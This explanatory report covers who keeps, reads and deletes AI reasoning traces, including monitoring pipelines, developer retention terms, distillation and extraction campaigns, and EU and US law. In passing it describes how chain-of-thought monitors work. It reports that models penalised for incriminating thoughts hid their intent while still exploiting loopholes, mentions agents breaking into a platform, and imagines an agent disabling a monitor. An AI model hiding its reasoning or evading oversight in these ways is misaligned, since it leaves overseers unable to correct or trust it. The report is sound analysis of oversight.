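# Access and Retention Rules for AI Reasoning Traces

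## What is a reasoning trace, and why does it matter who keeps it?

A reasoning trace is the text that an AI model generates while it works towards an answer or an action. Researchers also call it a chain of thought (CoT). It tends to read like rough notes, in which the model restates the problem, sketches a plan, tries a calculation, finds a mistake and starts again. Users rarely see the full trace and instead get a summary, a status line or just the answer, depending on the product.

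Who keeps a reasoning trace hardly matters for simple questions, but it matters more once companies give models tools to search databases, send messages or run code for hours with little supervision. If such a model does something it should not, the trace may be the best plain-language record of what led up to it. Safety teams want to read traces for that reason, and an accident investigator or a court might too. But the trace also contains whatever people typed into the system and whatever the model looked up, so whoever keeps it as evidence also keeps other people's private information.

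### How a model comes to write one

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, computing each one from the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI says in its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking that its models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

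Training usually scores only a model's final answer, so it shapes the reasoning trace only through the trace's usefulness for that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that the trace may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intent to misbehave.

Korbak and colleagues also explain why models need the notes. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. So a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, models often write notes they don't need, but the researchers do not regard that habit as robust. OpenAI's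 guide for programmers gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a single response.

### One task from instruction to answer

In an invented case, a food wholesaler rents a model from an AI developer and has set it up as an agent, meaning that it can carry out tasks with tools. In its standing instructions, the wholesaler lets the agent read the payments ledger, forbids it to open personnel files, and orders it never to mention that the company plans to drop its freelance drivers in January. One morning a clerk asks the agent to find out why the company seems to have paid a driver twice in March, and to draft him a friendly note. The clerk adds that a manager made the mistake and wants it fixed before the audit.

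| Step | What the run contains | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | The wholesaler's standing rules and the clerk's request | Transcript |
| 2. Reasoning | Two equal payments could be a duplicate or two separate jobs. A manager made the error and an audit is near, so be quick and tactful. Fetch the March entries. | Raw trace and transcript |
| 3. Tool call | A query to the ledger for the driver's March payments | Transcript |
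| 4. Tool result | Two payments of €1,840, a day apart. A note on the second: "advance, in hospital, see personnel file" | Transcript |
| 5. Reasoning | Probably an advance. The personnel file would settle it, and this login opens personnel files, but the rules forbid that. Ask the clerk. Keep the January plan out of any note to the driver. | Raw trace and transcript |
| 6. Answer | The second payment looks like a deliberate advance, and the clerk should confirm this before anyone writes to the driver | Transcript |

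The raw trace is the text of steps 2 and 5, exactly as the model generated it. The transcript is the full record of the run, from the instructions to the answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version that stands in for the raw trace. Here it might read, "Checked the March payments. The second looks like an advance, so I will ask for confirmation." Everything in that summary is accurate, but it leaves out the personnel file.

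Commercial products follow roughly this layout. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, treats the whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls, results and answer as a single turn, with new reasoning possible after each tool result. The customer never receives the raw trace. A different model summarizes it, and the reasoning model does not receive the summary. The boundary between trace and tool call is less clear in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which can make tool calls in the middle of the chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. The raw traces of these models are open to the people who run them.

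Some useful records are outside the transcript. The wholesaler's personnel system presumably has its own log of who opened which file. The model does not write that log, so it is a good check on the trace's account of step 5.

### Four levels of access

Two people who say they have "seen the reasoning" may have seen quite different things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what they might have seen into four tiers, by how close each is to the model's own computation.

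At the first tier, an observer has the model's internal computation, which consists of the activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes each token) and the causal pathways between them. Nobody can read these as prose, but a researcher with the right tools can test whether the model internally represents some fact, such as "these files are off limits", and whether tampering with that representation changes what the model does. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that looked for security flaws in code. When they suppressed one internal signal associated with spotting a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed signals picked at random.

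The second tier is the raw trace. A reader of step 5 learns that the agent noticed its login would open the personnel files, and that it cited the rule as its reason for not opening them. The third tier is the processed trace, a summary or filtered version from which the reader learns the gist, that the agent suspected an advance. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The fourth tier is the explanation in the interface or the final report, which may be written to clarify, to comply with a policy or to persuade. The clerk sees only this explanation, and knows only that the payment needs checking.

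The paper's experiments cover only the first two tiers, on models whose weights anyone can download. Its argument about losses at lower tiers is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Still, in the wholesaler's case, leaving one sentence out of a summary is enough to prevent a reader from telling that the agent had a route to forbidden files.

Faithfulness and monitorability describe how useful a trace is. Faithfulness is how closely a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's relevant conduct or intentions from its trace and actions. Faithfulness is imperfect even when a model has no motive to conceal anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that right answers in grade-school mathematics often come with invalid traces.

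Monitorability does not require complete faithfulness, because a patchy trace can still contain the one sentence that reveals a plan, but it does require a competent monitor. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer for each of their security problems, and the panel still graded the analyses less accurately than a rule that marks every one correct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise treats monitorability as dependent on both how readable the model's trace is and how well the monitor reads it.

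### How monitoring works

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading reasoning traces, usually with another model, to flag harmful or unauthorised conduct. The first step is collection, in which a developer can give the monitor the model's actions, outputs, activations, trace or some combination of these. If the monitor received only the tool calls of the wholesaler's agent, it would have only one harmless query to the ledger to check.

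Next, the monitoring model reads the text with a description of what to look for, such as attempts to get around a restriction. It would probably flag the remark about the login in step 5, and the flag may include a level of urgency. A human reviewer then opens the transcript and checks what followed. In this run the agent made no call to the personnel system, so the reviewer closes the case as a false alarm. If the agent had made a call, someone would have had to respond. Korbak and colleagues mention blocking the action, replacing it with a safer one, or examining the case in more depth. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running models that follows the entire run and can pause the session and alert the user.

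Working systems do not always follow this order. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company revised its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Detectors first inspect the model's activations at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine tool actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

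This kind of monitoring doesn't require long storage, because a monitor can read a trace as the model writes it, and the developer could delete the text later that day. An investigator usually arrives later, with a question nobody had thought of at the time, and needs the trace to have been kept.

### What else the trace contains

Steps 2 and 5 are only a few lines long, but they concern four parties. The driver's hospital stay is personal data about his health. If the reasoning repeats the note from the ledger, deleting the ledger entry leaves the information in the trace. The January plan is the wholesaler's secret, and the trace mentions it because the model was taking care not to reveal it. The trace also contains the clerk's remark about the manager, which the clerk typed believing that only a machine would read it.

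The fourth party is the developer. A trace shows how the model breaks a task down and weighs a rule against a shortcut. A competitor with enough traces could train its own model to do the same, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI strips earlier reasoning out of a conversation when a customer switches to another model family or organisation, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. Several of Anthropic's recent models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

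OpenAI advised people who run gpt-oss not to show raw traces to end users. It warned that the traces might contain harmful material or reveal rules from the instructions that the operator never meant to disclose.

### Storage, access and purpose

When people demand that developers "keep the reasoning" or "open it up", they can confuse three separate decisions. Storage is about whether a copy of the trace exists and for how long, access is about who may open that copy, and purpose is about what the reader may do with the contents.

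Customers already routinely store reasoning traces they cannot read. Anthropic sends its customers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning alongside each summary. The customer's software stores the copy and returns it with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue. The wholesaler could therefore have step 5 on its own disks without being able to read it. OpenAI does much the same for customers with zero data retention, a contract setting under which a provider does not store inputs and outputs after processing, subject to stated exceptions. Such a file would satisfy a law that required only that the trace exist somewhere, but an investigator would also need the key to read it.

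Developers choose how much access to give to reasoning traces, and they can change that choice. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking to customers, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Korbak and colleagues worry that if users could see traces, developers would come under pressure to train them to look safe, which could make them useless for monitoring. They make no recommendation either way, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, declines to recommend public disclosure so that developers feel no outside pressure to sanitise the text.

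Purpose is the easiest of the three to overlook because it can change while the reader and the text stay the same. The wholesaler might open step 5 to check that its agent respects the ban on personnel files. The manager who reads that transcript would also learn what the clerk had typed about the mistake.

Inside a developer, the corresponding distinction is between reading traces to detect misconduct and using them to train the model. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a monitor reading models' traces could catch them exploiting loopholes. When the researchers penalised the incriminating thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. Rules that permit reading traces for safety should therefore specify whether the findings may be used in training. Traces can also influence training unintentionally. Redwood Research,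 an AI safety organisation, reviewed a case in which OpenAI discovered that some of its training had accidentally graded the chains of thought of recent models.

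## What do developers keep now, and what do they show their customers?

By default, OpenAI and Anthropic keep business customers' prompts and the models' outputs for about 30 days. Because the rules are written in those terms, it is not entirely clear whether they cover the raw trace, which the model generates but the customer rarely receives.

### Terms for business customers

Most business customers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. OpenAI stores two kinds of data from its API. Abuse monitoring logs, which the company uses to look for misuse, may contain prompts, responses and the output of automated classifiers. Application state is the data a feature must store to work, such as a saved conversation. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives one retention period for all API inputs and outputs, with a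 short list of exceptions. In a late 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic also set separate retention periods for flagged content.

| API terms | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Default period | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring logs. Application state varies, from nothing to "until deleted" | Deletion within 30 days |
| Flagged content | Longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to prevent harm, with no fixed limit | Up to 2 years for inputs and outputs, up to 7 years for safety scores |
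| Zero data retention | Needs OpenAI's approval. Keeps prompts and responses out of the logs | By agreement with Anthropic |
| Main exceptions | Images flagged as possible child abuse material, features that need storage, models that OpenAI withdraws from the setting | A separate 30-day rule for the most capable models |
| Reasoning traces | No mention | No mention in the 30-day rule |

OpenAI lists retention periods for more than two dozen parts of its API without mentioning reasoning. It might treat a raw trace as part of a response, or as OpenAI's own material, kept under other rules. The food wholesaler could not tell from this list whether step 5, in which its agent noted that the login opened personnel files, still exists a week later. Anthropic is a little clearer about summaries. It describes the block that holds the summary as generated content, separate from the final response,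 so the summary is presumably an output. It is less clear whether the raw trace is one too.

Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI may exclude a model from a particular customer's zero data retention, with advance written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. Some features, such as saved conversations, never qualify. The law can also lengthen any of these retention periods, as a court's preservation order did for OpenAI.

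### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even for organisations that had zero data retention for other models. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that a provider cannot compare requests if it discards each one after answering it. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through, and espionage campaigns may only become visible across many requests.

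Anthropic restricted its own staff's access to conversations at the same time. Staff could open a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read the conversations using tools that prevented copying, and a log they could not alter recorded every access.

Customers objected anyway. An Anthropic report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* had predicted these objections and warned of "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. Anthropic then decided against a similar requirement for the latest version of its Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

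The competitors did not follow. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls. If the automated check finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but not the text. The customer can share the text, for instance to appeal a decision.

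Anthropic arrived at a similar design in November. Its business customers must still keep prompts and responses from Mythos and Fable for 30 days, but they can now store them in their own cloud storage, with their own encryption keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, will occasionally scan the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. Alerts go to both Anthropic and the customer, but only the customer can open the transcript that triggered the alert.

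Under these arrangements, an investigator may have to get records from the customer, because the developer may know that something happened on a certain day but have no record to hand over. This is a problem if the customer is the suspect. If the stored responses include encrypted reasoning, the investigator also needs Anthropic, because only the customer can open the store and only Anthropic can decrypt the reasoning.

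### Consumer accounts and internal use

Consumers have fewer choices about data retention. Zero data retention has never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic's June rule did not change its consumer plans because the company already kept inputs and outputs from those plans for safety.

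A Claude user can delete a conversation at any time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days. Under an October 2025 version of the same policy, Anthropic kept chats and coding sessions for up to five years if the user allowed it to train on them. So a clerk who tries the payments question on a personal account could leave a far longer record than the wholesaler's agent does.

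All of these terms are promises to customers about customers' content. They do not set a retention period for the traces a developer's own agents produce while it trains or tests a model or uses one on its own code. The developer has both the raw text of those traces and any keys. It may still have duties to its employees and to people whose data the agents encounter, but it does not have to honour a customer's request to delete those traces.

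### What a customer receives in place of the raw trace

A customer may get the reasoning in one of several forms, and each would tell the wholesaler something different about step 5.

| Form | What arrives | What the wholesaler can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The full text as generated | That the agent noticed a route to forbidden files, and the reason it gave for not taking it |
| Summarised | A short rewrite by another model | That the agent suspected an advance |
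| Omitted | An empty field where the summary would be | That the model did some reasoning |
| Encrypted | A string of unreadable characters | Nothing, although its software can send the string back |

A customer can receive both a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy of it. Anthropic lets programmers choose whether the summary appears, and some models omit it by default. The encrypted copy comes in a separate field called the signature. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching his session logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text.

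The form in which customers see a model's reasoning can depend on what they pay. In 2025, Anthropic told customers who needed the full thinking of its Claude 4 models to contact its sales team, and described this need as rare.

With the encrypted copy, a provider that has promised to keep nothing can still serve an agent in the middle of a task. While the wholesaler's agent waits for the ledger, the provider can delete its copy of the reasoning so far, because the wholesaler's software will send the encrypted block back with the March payments. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes the same exchange for OpenAI's models and notes that the provider therefore doesn't need to store the reasoning.

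This shows that a model can work through a long task without its developer retaining the trace. It also means that a customer who deletes old files may destroy the only copy. A law that required retention would have to specify whether the developer or the customer must keep the block, and require the developer to keep the key for the same period.

### Why developers withhold raw traces

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024. In an explanation quoted in PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*, the company cited user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

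Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, explains that OpenAI wanted to monitor the model's thoughts without first filtering them, and unfiltered thoughts can contain harmful content that breaks the rules for answers. This is a reasonable case for not showing customers raw traces, but not for deleting them, since OpenAI wanted its own staff to be able to read them.

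A developer can hide part of a trace and show the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking except for harmful passages, which came back encrypted in what AWS calls redacted thinking blocks. AWS's *Thinking encryption* suggests a sentence customers can use to tell their users that some reasoning "has been automatically encrypted for safety reasons". This might frustrate an auditor, because the encrypted passages could well be the ones that matter, but a programmer would still have most of the trace.

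Trade secrets are a broader concern. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that full traces could expose a company's prompting methods, training strategies and datasets to competitors. They also describe how flexible companies can be about what they display. OpenAI's website at first did not display o1's reasoning. It began to show more, though still in condensed form, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and displayed the model's long and apparently raw traces on its own website.

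Distillation is the most concrete commercial worry, and developers now also present it as a safety problem, because a student model can pick up a teacher model's skills without the teacher's safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls reasoning traces a prime target and says that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker can collect. Sometimes a small number is enough. Chen and colleagues cite a model that was trained on curated traces for only 1,000 questions and beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

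People are trying to extract these traces. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but was not sure that all the operators were a single actor. It said that nobody had broken the encryption or reached a database, but did not disclose how many attempts succeeded. Independent researchers had also recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but could no longer do so after the companies acknowledged their report.

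OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, confirms the widely repeated figure that the average success rate of attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. The first number is for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and the second is for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones, so both the model and its safeguards had changed. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports. These internal tests used automated attackers. They support the claim that the defences improved a great deal against the attacks OpenAI tried, but a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

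The report also describes an OpenAI experiment on whether hiding the traces achieves anything. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive security work. One copy learned from what a customer would normally see, including summaries and tool use, and the other also had the exact traces. After the first round of training, the student with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After a further round of reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested and fell behind with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

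OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of dangerous cyber skills. That seems fair for well-resourced attackers, but a student model evidently learns a good deal from the visible material too. The experiment also concerns traces that an outsider can copy and train on. An investigator who reads a few hundred transcripts on the developer's premises and leaves without a copy poses a much smaller risk.

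### What customers lose

Customers have complained about hidden reasoning from the start. Landymore quotes the developer Simon Willison, who in 2024 called it "a big step backwards" that he could run a complex prompt without seeing how the model had evaluated it. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what their agents do. He thinks the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so without it a bad process runs longer before anyone notices.

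O'Shei offers no figures for how often this happens. Even without the trace, the wholesaler's own systems can record every tool call and result, which would be enough to establish that an agent had opened a personnel file. But those records can't establish whether the agent misread the rule or understood it and went ahead. A clearer instruction might fix a misreading, while an agent that ignores a rule it understood is one the wholesaler has reason to stop using.

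Defences against extraction can also hinder debugging. Programmers often investigate a failure by replaying the run with one message changed. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's new protections make the API drop the reasoning that followed any message the customer edits. The replayed agent then has to reason again from that point and may not repeat the mistake.

As a compromise, Chen and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers the raw traces, businesses licensed access, and everyone else short, readable explanations. They would bar businesses from using the traces to reverse-engineer a model. Such a contract would suit the wholesaler, which only wants to know why its agent did something, but it would do little to stop the operators of several thousand fraudulent accounts.

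### What storage would cost

Chen and colleagues also list storage among the arguments against full disclosure, on the grounds that generating, storing and checking detailed traces adds significant overhead. They do not put a number on it. The following is arithmetic on an assumed volume, and no company has published it as its own figure. Suppose that a developer's models generate one trillion reasoning tokens a day, and that each token takes up four bytes as plain text:

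1,000,000,000,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 4 terabytes (TB) a day

4 TB × 182.5 days = 730 TB over six months, before compression

That would fit on 31 hard drives of 24 TB each. With a six-month retention period, the total would also stop growing at that size, because each day the developer would delete as much as it added. If cloud storage cost $20 per terabyte per month, another assumption, storing it all would cost $14,600 a month. Ten times the tokens, with three copies of everything, would raise the bill to $438,000 a month, which a company that can pay to run models on that scale can also afford.

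The storage estimate depends heavily on what "the reasoning" includes. Tool results can contain whole documents and images, so a full transcript may be much larger than its trace. The model's activations are larger still. If one layer of a network produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, a trillion tokens a day would produce 20,000 TB of data daily from that layer alone. Storage cost is a serious objection to keeping activations for every run, but not to keeping raw text.

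The disks are probably the cheapest part of keeping raw traces. The traces also need to be secured, because a leading model's traces would be valuable to anyone trying to distill it and would contain private details such as the driver's hospital stay and the wholesaler's January plan. Security involves controls like those Anthropic uses for 30 days of data, which include approved reviewers, restricted tools and tamper-proof access logs. People have to build, staff and check these controls.

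To find one agent's run from March, an investigator needs an index that links the trace to the account, the model version and the tool logs, and the index itself contains sensitive information. If the developer wants another model to read every stored trace, that model has to process a trillion tokens for each day of records, which would almost certainly cost far more than storage.

Deletion takes work because the developer has to remove traces from every backup, index and extract that staff made. It must also exclude any records that a court or safety investigators have told it to preserve, and apply the right retention period to each customer. If the driver asks the wholesaler to erase the note about his hospital stay, the traces that repeat it may be in encrypted blocks that the wholesaler can't search.

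A developer may also lose business. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg that customers' fees for storing the required 30 days of data would be "immaterial" next to their other cloud storage costs. The objections to Anthropic's June rule were about who held the data.

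## Does any law already require developers to keep reasoning traces?

The European Union, California and New York laws for AI developers don't list raw reasoning traces among the records developers must keep. They do require other records, and the EU's rule on logs might cover reasoning text if a court reads the rule broadly.

Most existing duties concern either event logs or safety documents. An event log lists what a system did and when, for example "09:14, query to payments ledger, two rows returned". A safety document describes the developer's precautions, such as how it tested whether its model respects limits on access. The food wholesaler's agent could leave a complete event log, and its developer could hold years of safety documents, even if nobody kept step 5, in which the agent noted that its login opened personnel files. Only a duty to keep raw traces would ensure that this step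 was kept.

| Rule | Who must keep the record | Record | How long | Who may demand it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | At least 6 months | The competent authority, on a reasoned request | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same logs, where they control them | At least 6 months | Authorities, through a duty to cooperate | Same dates |
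| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, plus incident information for the riskiest models | No period for traces | The EU's AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Records of safety work and of serious incidents | 10 years and 5 years | The AI Office | From signature |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years | The attorney general, through enforcement | 1 January 2026 |
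| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Large developers of frontier models | Safety framework and incident reports | No period for traces | State officials | 1 January 2027 |
| US securities Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Business communications | At least 3 years | Securities regulators | In force |

The EU defines a provider as whoever develops a system and markets it or puts it to use under their own name, and a deployer as an organisation that uses a system.

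### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most detailed logging rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Cooley lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, biometrics and critical infrastructure as examples. An agent that looks up a driver's payments is probably outside these categories. If the wholesaler asked the same agent to choose which freelance drivers to drop in January, it would probably fall under the employment category, which includes decisions to end work contracts.

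Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers.

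Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. OpenAI and Anthropic now let customers hold the data in their own cloud accounts. If the developer never receives the logs under this arrangement, it has nothing to keep, so the duty would fall on the wholesaler. Encrypted reasoning is a harder case, because the Act has no rule for a record whose holder lacks the key.

A competent authority that wants a provider's logs must make a reasoned request under Article 21 of the EU AI Act. The provider must then give access to the logs it controls, and the authority must treat them as confidential. A provider that fails to keep its logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

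Article 73 of the Act also comes close to requiring providers to preserve evidence. After a serious incident, a provider may not alter a high-risk system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This plainly covers retraining the model. It is much less clear that deleting a trace counts as altering the system, since the system still works the same way.

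### The 2026 delay

High-risk systems were due to come under these rules from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that sort job applications, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The recitals of the law's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

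The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26, but it could still narrow the effect of some of them. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit for AI in certain products, where the law on those products already gives equal or better protection. These duties can include Articles 12, 19 and 21 but not Article 26, so a hospital might have to keep logs for a medical device even if the Commission had excused the manufacturer.

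Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to Cooley, a provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties, as long as the design does not materially change. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never need a compliant log. In practice, the exemption may be short, because developers replace their models every few months and a new model could well count as a material change.

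### Does "events" include reasoning text?

Article 12 does not mention reasoning traces, so the answer depends on what counts as an event. The best argument for including them is that the log is supposed to help people identify risks, and some risks can be found only in the trace. Suppose the wholesaler's agent ranks the freelance drivers and puts the driver with the duplicate payment last. The event log shows that the agent read his attendance record and the payments ledger, and then produced a ranking. Only the trace shows that the agent marked him down because he had been in hospital.

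However, the Act's wording suggests that logs need not include reasoning traces. An event is ordinarily something that happens at a particular time, and a system can record that the model reasoned for eight seconds at 09:15 without recording what it wrote. The Act specifies in detail what logs must contain at a minimum for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people by features such as their faces. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include how the system reached its conclusion.

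Current practice also favours the narrow reading. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes present logging as mostly inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, and argues that this is not enough to comply. It proposes that logs also show how people and systems shared the work, including who had authority at each point, when a human checked the result and who made the final decision. Such logs would help establish whether the wholesaler's manager had reviewed the ranking or just clicked "approve". But even this proposal does not list the model's reasoning among the things to record.

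The narrow reading therefore seems more likely to prevail, at least for systems whose tool calls and outputs reveal the important risks. The drivers' case is a good reason for an exception, which a regulator could justify by citing the purposes in Article 12. No court has ruled on the question because the duty does not apply yet.

A provider's design choices might also bring reasoning text under the Act. If a system automatically writes the trace into the same log as the tool calls, the trace arguably becomes part of a log that Article 19 requires the provider to keep for six months. A provider can avoid this question by never logging the trace, so the rule gives cautious companies some incentive to record less, although it is meant to make them record more.

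### Documentation duties for general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to the model that the wholesaler's agent runs on. The Act classifies it as a general-purpose model because it can do many kinds of task and other companies can build products on it. Duties for such models have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

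Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider to keep technical documentation up to date, including a description of how it trained and tested the model. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could affect large parts of the public. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents. Neither article sets a retention period for the text a model generates.

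A provider can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documents that every provider must have and leaves the extra documentation for systemic-risk models to the Safety and Security chapter. The Code's most relevant passage on lost evidence is in the recitals of that second chapter, where Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, explain that companies cannot wait until after a serious incident to start collecting information about it, because by then the information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". They conclude that developers need processes for tracking relevant information beforehand.

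This describes well what happens to a trace that is deleted after 30 days. But a recital explains a rule's purpose and does not itself impose a duty. A developer could say that it tracks incidents through tool logs, automated alerts and customer complaints, and that the Code lets it choose how to do so.

The Code is more specific about what a developer must report once it knows of a serious incident. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the required details include the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The developer must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A developer without the trace could still describe the chain of events from its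 tool logs, but it might be unable to establish the root cause.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk-management work for at least ten years and incident documentation for at least five. These records concern the developer's decisions and findings. If the developer's staff copied step 5 into an incident file, the developer would have to keep that copy for at least five years, but it could still delete the original and every other trace from the same day on schedule.

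The Code gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. Under the Code, outside evaluators should also get access to chains of thought where these are available. Neither passage specifies how long developers should keep traces from ordinary use. Evaluators can read traces generated during a test even if the developer has stored none from earlier use.

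### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks.

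The law has a narrow retention rule. A developer may redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages from the safety documents it publishes, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule would preserve a paragraph about how the developer monitors its agents, but not the reasoning traces that the monitor read.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. But developers must report a model that deceives them to defeat its controls or monitoring even if no harm results, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk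 of catastrophe.

That category is hard to apply without a reasoning trace. Suppose a tool log shows that an agent switched off a monitoring process. The agent may have been closing a program it thought had stalled, or it may have been hiding something, and the law treats these cases differently. A developer that has deleted the reasoning may be unable to tell whether it was required to report the incident to the state.

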